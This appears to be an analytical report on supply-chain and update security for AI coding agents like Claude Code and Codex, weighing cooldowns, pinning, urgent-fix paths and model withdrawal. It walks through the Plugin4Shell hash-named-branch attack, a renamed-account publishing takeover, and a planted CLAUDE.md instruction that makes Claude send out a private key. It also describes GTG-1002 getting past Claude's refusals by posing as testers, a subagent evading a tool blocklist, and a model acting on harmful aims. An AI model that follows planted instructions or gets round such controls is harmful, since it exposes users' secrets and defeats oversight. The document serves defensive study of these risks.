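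The attackers published these versions through the project's genuine build pipeline. A checksum would have matched, because users received exactly the file that the pipeline had built. The publishing credentials were also genuine, and the provenance attestation correctly recorded that the project's workflow had built the package from the project's repository.

Another common precaution, turning off the scripts that npm runs during installation, wouldn't have been enough, because the malicious code was in the package's main file and ran when a program loaded it. GMO Flatt recommended combining several defences, including npm's "min-release-age" setting, which makes npm ignore versions younger than a chosen age.

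Other attackers got valid provenance the same way in 2026. On June 1, one published malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages within 72 seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that the attacker used a maintainer's account to put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches of the repository. The rules protecting the main branch did not apply there. On August 4, an attacker did much the same to keyv, a library with about 127 million weekly downloads.

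In a smaller attack on September 9, someone with access to the repository of a package called dforge-mcp edited only three lines so that any change to the main branch would start a release. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* quotes the security company CloudSEK: "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." The attestation is still in a public log and records the attacker's commit. That helped investigators afterwards, but it didn't protect anyone who installed the package.

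A missing provenance attestation can be a warning sign if the package's earlier releases had one. GitHub writes that the community investigates when a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing, because an attacker with stolen credentials may have uploaded the new version. A valid attestation, though, is only weak evidence that a release is safe.

npm has since added a human step. According to npm's documentation, trusted publishing configurations created after September 3, 2026 allow staged publishing by default, in which a maintainer must approve an uploaded version before users can get it. Maintainers can still permit direct publishing, and older configurations keep working as before. The approval should stop an intruder who can only change the repository, but not one who also controls the maintainer's npm login.

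### A right to publish that went with a name

Trusted publishing had a flaw that let outsiders publish without stealing anything. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that npm identified the authorised repository only by its name, such as "alice/toolkit".

Suppose Alice authorises the GitHub repository "alice/toolkit" to publish her npm package, and later renames her GitHub account. The name "alice" becomes free, so an attacker can register it, create a new "alice/toolkit" and add a workflow file with the expected filename. When that workflow runs, GitHub confirms that it belongs to "alice/toolkit", and npm lets it publish Alice's package.

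GitHub also gives every repository and owner a permanent number, which a new repository under the old name wouldn't share. GitHub included both numbers in the identity token, but npm didn't check them. Bloom Security, which found the flaw, carried out the whole attack on one of its own packages. The resulting release had a valid provenance attestation that named the attacker's repository.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. That averages only several hundred each, so most of them were obscure. An attacker couldn't have used the flaw against Codex while OpenAI kept its GitHub account name, since outsiders can't create repositories under it. But a harness may depend on packages from much smaller projects, and agents install many packages themselves. In Adebayo (2026), *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*,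 Bloom estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine. It also reports stopping a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. Bloom sells protection against such installations, and the estimate comes from its own customers' data.

Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, 2026, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on October 2. An unused publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub didn't say whether it had also tied older configurations to their repositories' permanent identities. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

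AsyncAPI's attackers used the project's own repository, so a user could not have caught them by comparing the attestation with the project's current repository. That check could have caught Bloom's researchers, who used a different repository with the right name.

### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

Coding agents also receive updates to plugins, which add instructions and tools. A plugin marketplace lists where to download each plugin's code, usually a git repository. The marketplace can pin a plugin to a commit, a snapshot of the code that git identifies by a 40-character hash. This should let an organisation review a plugin once and keep getting the same code.

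Plugin4Shell, the flaw that Google declined to patch in Gemini CLI, defeats this. AIR, which sells security for agent add-ons, published it on September 17, 2026. The attack on Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot goes as follows:

1. The attacker controls a plugin's repository and offers a harmless version. The marketplace reviews it and pins its hash.
2. The attacker creates a branch, a named line of development, and uses that hash as its name. The branch contains malicious code, and the attacker makes it the repository's default.
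3. The agent asks git for the pinned hash. Git finds both a commit and a branch that fit, and picks the branch.
4. The agent doesn't check which code it received. It installs the malicious version and reports that it installed the pinned one.

Gemini CLI had a different version of the flaw, in which the attacker names the branch "FETCH_HEAD", the label git uses for whatever it has just downloaded.

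AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because plugins update in the background by default in Claude Code and Codex. The swap reaches installed plugins when the marketplace moves the pin to a new version, according to AIR's explanation quoted in Help Net Security. The victim does nothing, but the attacker still needs to control the repository and, to reach an existing installation, get a new version past the marketplace's review. The git host must also allow branches named like hashes, which Bitbucket and privately run git servers do but GitHub doesn't.

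Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, dated June 16, soon after AIR reported the flaw. OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0, and Digital Matters found the new check listed in the Codex changelog. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published. According to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, replied that its platform blocks such branch names, and the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere.

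AIR has a commercial interest in the finding. It writes that no marketplace can fully fix the flaw, but also that customers of its own marketplace and filter weren't affected. These statements could both be true if, for example, AIR's products offered only plugins hosted on GitHub or blocked the altered code separately. AIR's claim to have found the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem is hard to accept, because an attacker had put code into Amazon Q's official release a year earlier. But two vendors fixed the flaw, which is good evidence that it was real.

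Many plugins have no version pin to bypass. Red Hat (2026) describes Claude Code plugins with neither a pinned version nor a content hash, so anyone who reinstalls one gets whatever is on the default branch at that moment.

### What does waiting protect against?

A cooldown is a deliberate wait between a version's publication and its installation. The user doesn't have to detect anything, because others install the version first and the user installs it only if nobody has withdrawn it by the end of the wait.

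Waiting one day before updating would have avoided the malicious release in most of the recent cases. The malicious releases of Cline, Nx Console and Cursor's copy of the Claude Code extension were available for between 18 minutes and about 11 hours. The bad version of dforge-mcp was the latest version for less than 36 minutes. The malicious Axios library that ran in OpenAI's signing workflow was available for about three hours, so a one-day minimum age would have kept it out. Amazon Q's altered extension is a possible exception, because it may have stayed available for more than a day.

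These short lifetimes depend on other people updating without waiting, however. If every user waited a day, no user's machine would show suspicious activity during that day, and a bad release would reach everyone on the second day unless someone had found it by other means. Phorion noticed the Cursor attack because the code was already running on users' computers.

Some malicious packages can be detected before they harm anyone. GitHub says it scans every version of every npm package, and security companies inspect new packages too. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* describes researchers at two companies watching 50 to 100 more packages being compromised every few minutes during the keyv attack. That worm spread conspicuously, but a stealthier attacker could write code that stays inactive for a week, and an automated scan might miss it. The malicious code in dforge-mcp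 was one line in a 99-kilobyte file and ran only when someone started the program.

A cooldown also has to count from the right date. The attacker in the Cursor case altered copies of extension versions that Anthropic had already published. If an editor had calculated the extension's age from Anthropic's original publication date, an old version with new malicious contents would have passed the cooldown check. A signature or a trusted checksum protects better against that attack.

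Pinning a version doesn't give the same protection as a cooldown. A team that pinned one of the malicious Red Hat versions would keep installing it for as long as npm or the team's own storage had a copy. A cooldown makes the team less likely to pin a malicious version, because it gives others time to find the malware first.

### How many fixes does a delay hold back?

The cost of waiting can be estimated with Little's law, a result from the study of queues. It states that the average number of items in a queue equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. Here, a fix joins the queue when the provider publishes it and leaves when the user starts running it:

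outstanding fixes = fix rate × delay

Pik's count of just over thirty Claude Code fixes covers about 64 days, which gives a rate of about 0.47 fixes a day.

| Delay for every release | Calculation | Average number of outstanding fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.47 × 1 | About 0.5 |
| 7 days | 0.47 × 7 | About 3.3 |
| 30 days | 0.47 × 30 | About 14 |

The seven-day row roughly describes Claude Code's stable track. The thirty-day row describes a team that installs each release exactly thirty days after it comes out. A team that instead updates to the newest version once a month waits only 15 days for a fix on average, because some fixes come out just before the update and others just after. It has about seven fixes outstanding on average, rising to 14 just before each update.

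The delay should include the time before a restart. A developer who waits a day for the release and then another day before restarting Claude Code has about 0.9 fixes outstanding, not 0.5.

The result is an average based on a security vendor's count of flaws that vary in severity. Fixes also come in batches. Pik notes that version 2.1.98, released on April 9, contained eleven security fixes. A user with a seven-day delay would have gone without all eleven for the next week. If all eleven are in Pik's total, that week accounts for more than a third of the seven-day average.

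The formula also treats each day of delay as equally dangerous, but a flaw becomes more dangerous once attackers know about it. Anthropic fixed Plugin4Shell three months before AIR published the details, and its release notes didn't mention the fix. Someone who installed every Claude Code release thirty days late would still have had the fix two months before publication. OpenAI's changelog named the corresponding check, so attackers who read it had a hint as soon as the fix came out.

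The evidence supports a short wait rather than a long one. Attackers have repeatedly published malicious releases and got them onto developers' machines, whereas Pik knew of no attacks on users who were late to install the Claude Code fixes he studied. With a one-day delay, users are missing about half a fix on average, and most of the malicious releases above were gone within a day. Extending the delay to thirty days leaves users missing more than 13 additional fixes, and the extra time protects only against malware that nobody finds within the first day. The case for waiting even one day is weaker for Claude Code's native installer, since none of the known attacks came through Anthropic's own download servers.

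### Research on pinning and cooldowns

*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) studied the same tradeoff for ordinary software packages. It reconstructed which versions npm would have installed for real packages at different past dates, then simulated the effect of developers pinning the packages they used directly. As expected, pinning left projects with more outdated and vulnerable packages. Surprisingly, it could also increase exposure to malicious updates in projects with many dependencies.

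The researchers attribute this to the way npm chooses versions. A project's pins cover only the packages it names, but those packages depend on others, and npm may still install the newest versions of those. They therefore examined collective pinning, in which the maintainers of many packages pin together.

Their first result probably holds for a coding agent too, because a pinned harness keeps its old flaws. The second result applies less well to the agent itself, because Claude Code's npm package now installs a finished program with its libraries built in, so pinning the package also pins nearly all the harness code. The second result applies more directly to the projects that an agent works on.

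Later work provides evidence against delaying updates. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave coding agents 60 programming tasks across six package systems without telling them which packages to use. The agents often wrote down an outdated version from memory, Claude Code in 42 of 146 usable runs (29%) and OpenCode, with a different model, in 54 of 139 (39%). Both agents chose an outdated version in every task for GitHub's build workflows, where they had no package manager to look up the newest one, but in none of the npm tasks.

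The researchers then added YUL, a hook that checks each version an agent tries to use. If a newer one exists, the hook blocks the action and shows the agent what to use instead. The agents ended on the latest version in 93% and 96% of the runs where they had first chosen an outdated one. Sharma and colleagues mention cooldowns only as making the problem worse, because they keep outdated packages in use longer.

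Their experiment measured how old the packages were, not whether anyone could have attacked the project. Many of the outdated versions may have had no known flaw. A rule that always requires the latest version would also have steered agents to the malicious AsyncAPI packages while those were the latest. If a team combined YUL with npm's minimum-age setting, the hook could require a version that npm won't install. Neither study compares the harm from malicious releases with the harm from late fixes, and a team would need that comparison to choose the length of a cooldown.

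### Who decides that a fix is urgent?

A uniform delay holds back a fix for a flaw under attack for as long as a change to a menu. A fast path would install urgent releases immediately and delay only the others. Suppose three of Pik's thirty fixes were urgent. With a uniform seven-day delay, a user would be missing about 3.3 fixes on average, including 0.3 urgent ones. A fast path would reduce the total only to about 3.0, but none of the missing fixes would be urgent.

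Letting urgent security fixes skip the cooldown works only if an attacker can't use the same exemption. Whoever stole Cline's publishing token could have labeled the malicious release an urgent security fix, and every updater that trusted the label would have skipped the cooldown. The label therefore has to come from someone whose credentials are separate from those used to publish.

The provider knows the most about flaws in its own software, but Anthropic doesn't label all its security fixes. Public advisories are more consistent and come through a different system, but several appeared weeks or months after the fix. Security companies can be faster, though they benefit commercially when a flaw seems serious. Pik recommends that each organisation assign someone to read every release's security notes and decide whether to raise its own minimum version. This check doesn't depend on the provider's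 publishing system, but Claude Code has roughly one release a day, and few solo developers will read the notes for each one.

The provider could decide which updates are urgent and still keep that decision separate from publishing. It could sign urgent notices with a key that its build system can't access and require a second employee to approve each one, much as The Update Framework separates its roles. The notice would have to specify an exact version and checksum. If it specified only "2.1.300 or later", an attacker who published a malicious 2.1.301 the same day could use the notice to spread it.

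Anthropic already has part of such a system, since in 2025 Claude Code apparently fetched its minimum version number from Anthropic's servers rather than from npm. Someone with only a stolen npm token couldn't have changed that number.

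## How much safety does the power to update provide?

A fast update helps only if new harness code can remove the danger. New code can fix a faulty permission check, but it does little to stop a user who wants the agent to do harm. The table compares four situations, using times from the earlier examples of a developer who restarts Claude Code daily and a build server with a frozen image.

| Situation | What a harness update can do | How soon | Server-side control that would do more |
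|---|---|---|---|
| A careful user has a faulty harness | Repair the fault | A day to several weeks | None repairs it, but refusing to serve faulty versions ends the exposure sooner |
| Planted text misleads the agent | Limit what the misled agent can do | A day to several weeks | Screening text before the model reads it; a model that resists better |
| The model itself behaves badly | Add limits around the model | A day to several weeks | Withdrawing or replacing the model |
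| The user intends harm | Very little | Never, if the user declines it | Detecting the activity and banning the account |

### A careful user with a faulty harness

Before version 2.1.162 of Claude Code, released on June 3, 2026, a developer could forbid the program to read a folder of passwords, but the rule didn't cover two of its search tools. According to Pik, they still listed the forbidden files and returned their contents. Only new code could fix this, because the developer's rule was already correct.

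A filter on Anthropic's servers could have helped a little by detecting what looked like a password in the next prompt. But by then the password would already have left the machine, and the server might have had no record that the user had forbidden Claude to read it. Refusing to serve every version before 2.1.162 would have ended the exposure, but it would also have interrupted everyone still using those versions.

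### An agent misled by text it reads

In Pik's example of prompt injection through the "find" flaw, an attacker plants an instruction in a project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions for Claude. The planted instruction tells Claude to run a find command that reads the developer's private login key and sends it to the attacker. If the developer had allowed all find commands, versions before 2.1.113 ran this command without asking.

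The update removed one thing that a misled agent could do without approval, but an attacker can look for another, and Claude is no better at recognising the planted instruction. A better-trained model or a new filter on the servers can keep the agent from being misled in the first place, though neither catches everything. Vyskočil and colleagues doubt that adding a second AI to supervise the first would solve this, because an attacker who can trick one may be able to trick both.

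One recommended defense is to treat the model, the text it reads and the code it writes as untrusted, and to run the agent in a container that the harness doesn't control. Even the agent's key to the model service should stay outside the container, since a misled agent could send it to someone else. This protection can work against a new trick before the provider has written an update or trained a filter. It depends on the user setting up the container, and on the container having no flaw that lets the agent escape.

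### A model that itself behaves badly

A model could also pursue a harmful aim that nobody gave it. The provider could respond with an update that requires approval for more actions or tightens the sandbox. But the same model would still be producing the tool calls, and an agent running outside a sandbox could in principle edit the settings file that controls updates. The provider can do more by withdrawing the model from its servers.

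On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute. The script got an answer just before 9:58 p.m. and an error naming Opus 4.8 as an alternative at 9:59. Anthropic had therefore cut off a user of its service less than five hours after the order, without him having to install anything.

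Withdrawing a misbehaving model would probably take longer, because the provider would first have to notice the problem and trace it to the model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), an analysis of how people could lose control of AI systems, sets a stricter standard, requiring overseers to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the system can carry it out. A five-hour withdrawal doesn't meet that standard if the agent can delete a database in a minute. A sandbox already on the machine can, so an update that installs one may prevent damage that withdrawing the model later can't undo.

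### A user who intends harm

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

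The operators built an attack framework around Claude Code. The framework divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations a second.

Claude's training should have made it refuse. The operators got past this by claiming to work for legitimate security companies testing defences, and each task looked harmless by itself. Anthropic says it eventually detected the sustained activity. A provider can see such a pattern across many requests, whereas a permission check on one machine applies only to the next command.

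Over the following ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Anthropic did not mention any change to Claude Code, and none of the measures it listed depended on updating the client.

An update would have achieved little anyway. Claude Code's permission prompts protect the user, who in this case was the attacker and could approve everything. If Anthropic had released a version that refused to scan other people's networks, the group could have turned off the updater and kept the old version. A forced minimum version is harder to avoid, but the version check runs on the attacker's own machine, where a skilled programmer could remove it.

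The group could also have moved to another harness. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every kind of attacker it investigated now uses GTG-1002's way of working, and that free, downloadable programs such as PentAGI provide much of the same machinery.

Bans don't depend on the attacker's cooperation, and Anthropic uses them often. It studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. But a ban can come late. In one of the 2026 cases, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another, an attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Neither a ban nor an update is likely to come in time to stop an attack that fast, so victims still need their own defences.

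### The argument for being able to withdraw a model

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) argue in *Deployment corrections* that developers of the most advanced models should keep the ability to restrict or withdraw them after release. Testing before release can't find every danger, they write, because some dangers appear only when a model interacts with real attackers or other systems. People also make a released model more capable by giving it tools or building agents around it, and a coding harness does both.

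The power to withdraw is of little use without preparation. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide in advance what would trigger a restriction and who can order it, to reserve the right in their contracts, and to arrange substitutes for customers who depend on the model. Some restrictions should start automatically, because people may have little time to decide. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour.

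Their list has five groups of measures, designed for models that customers reach over a network. Most of them also work when the harness is on the user's machine:

| Measure | Example | With an installed coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on users | Block a person or group | The servers can do this without an update |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | The servers can do this without an update |
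| Limits on capabilities | Filter outputs; restrict the model's autonomy | The servers can filter; the harness can ask for approval more often |
| Limits on uses | Restrict which tools the model can use | The servers can block tool calls; the harness can remove tools |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model | The servers can stop answering, but the program stays on the disk |

Limits on autonomy and tools are best placed in the harness, because it carries out the model's tool calls. An update can add these limits for users who accept it. O'Brien and colleagues don't list replacing software on a customer's machine, and they exclude open-source models because developers largely can't enforce restrictions on them. If the model runs locally, these limits could come only through a harness update, which the user can refuse.

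According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), corrections are one layer of defence among several and need continuous logging and monitoring to be effective. Both are harder with a local agent, because its fullest records may be on the user's disk.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) divides the work between the provider and the organisation using the agent. The provider might revoke access or go back to an earlier model that it knows to be safe, while the organisation disables affected applications and connections. This division suits coding agents because withdrawing the model doesn't stop a script that the agent has already started. The machine's owner has to stop the script and cancel any passwords it can use.

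*AI Debris* (2026) proposes that someone formally take responsibility for the risks that remain after a system is withdrawn. When Google stopped serving Gemini CLI's consumer users, for example, it couldn't remove the program or its unfixed plugin flaw from their disks.

### Does easy patching lead to careless releases?

If some dangers appear only in use, a provider has a reason to make its releases reversible, watch what happens and fix problems quickly. Anthropic relies partly on this argument. It says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards.

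The economics paper *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* supports the argument under certain assumptions. In its model, if regulators learn about harms only from real use, faster adoption is generally better because the harms come to light sooner. The case for speed is stronger if society can reverse the adoption.

In the case of Fable 5, the export controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and restored the model on July 1, less than three weeks after withdrawing it. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The update may not have prevented much harm, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could do everything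 described in the report.

However, easy repairs may make a provider less careful before release. *Sell First, Fix Later*, an economic model of software patching, explains why. Suppose a patch costs $100,000 to write and almost nothing to copy. The cost per customer is $100 with a thousand customers, but only ten cents with a million. A vendor therefore has a reason to sell a buggier product early and patch it once the vendor has more customers.

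In the same model, however, the monopolist releases the product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, so early release with bugs isn't necessarily bad for the public. *Patching the Cloud* extends this kind of analysis to vendors that run the software on their own servers. Such a vendor bears more of the cost of defects, yet it profits most by releasing even earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller share of them. If that result carries over to AI, a provider's control over a hosted model could weaken its release standards more than its ability to update a harness does.

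Who bears the harm may matter more than how easy the repair is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a technology whose risks society learns about over time. In the model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually at first and faster later, but companies depart from this course when they don't bear all the damage they cause. The organisations that GTG-1002 broke into weren't necessarily Anthropic's customers, so Anthropic wouldn't automatically bear their losses.

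Research on ordinary software also gives reason to doubt that frequent releases mean quick repairs. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues) notes that fast release cycles leave less time for testing, and that early studies found projects using them fix a smaller share of reported bugs. *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) found that Firefox's rapid releases prioritized issues that developers had addressed in the current cycle, while its traditional releases prioritized the backlog. A provider that ships a new version almost every day may still leave an old flaw unfixed.

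### What coding agents have shown so far

Pik writes that when Claude Code gets a new feature, the safety check for it usually comes later. For example, before version 2.1.153, subagents (helpers that Claude Code starts for parts of a task) could use outside tools that an employer had blocked, because Claude Code didn't apply the employer's list of forbidden tools to connections that subagents brought themselves.

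This fits the worry about careless releases, but it doesn't show that easy patching was the cause. Anthropic may have overlooked the connection between two features, and a longer test might have missed it too.

Anthropic also held back Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. At launch, only a small number of trusted partners could use it for defensive security work. In the month before the release, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It also deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. So a provider that can patch its servers within weeks may still do a lot of work before release, at least when it expects attackers to want the product.

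Small updates can also add up to a large change that nobody assesses as a whole. O'Brien and colleagues warn that incremental updates to a model may bring risks if they aren't assessed as a new model would be. Claude Code's auto mode became the default in several steps, each easier to approve than the whole change would have been. But this gradual approach also let Anthropic reverse the change for some scripted runs while keeping auto mode for everyone else.

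### What nobody has tested

No public study appears to compare the flaws in a coding agent that updates automatically with those in a similar agent that doesn't. Codex may allow such a comparison, because its background server began updating itself in September 2026. A researcher could count serious flaws per new feature before and after that date. The comparison would be rough, because the product changed in other ways too, but it would be more direct evidence than economic models of other software.

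Providers also have little experience of withdrawing a model that many people depend on. Fable 5 had been out for only three days when Anthropic suspended it, and customers could switch to another Claude model. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about two older systems, Tay, which Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours, and Galactica, which Meta withdrew after three days. They expect companies to become more reluctant to withdraw a model as more customers build on it. The ability to withdraw a model quickly doesn't help if the provider is unwilling to use it.

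The argument for learning from use is weakest when the harm is permanent. O'Brien and colleagues note that banning a user no longer contains the harm once the user has obtained and circulated the design of a dangerous pathogen. The theft of a developer's source code can't be undone either, though it does less harm. Researchers and providers found most of the known harness flaws before anyone reported an attack that used them, so it is still unknown how much harm a serious flaw would do if providers learned of it from its victims.
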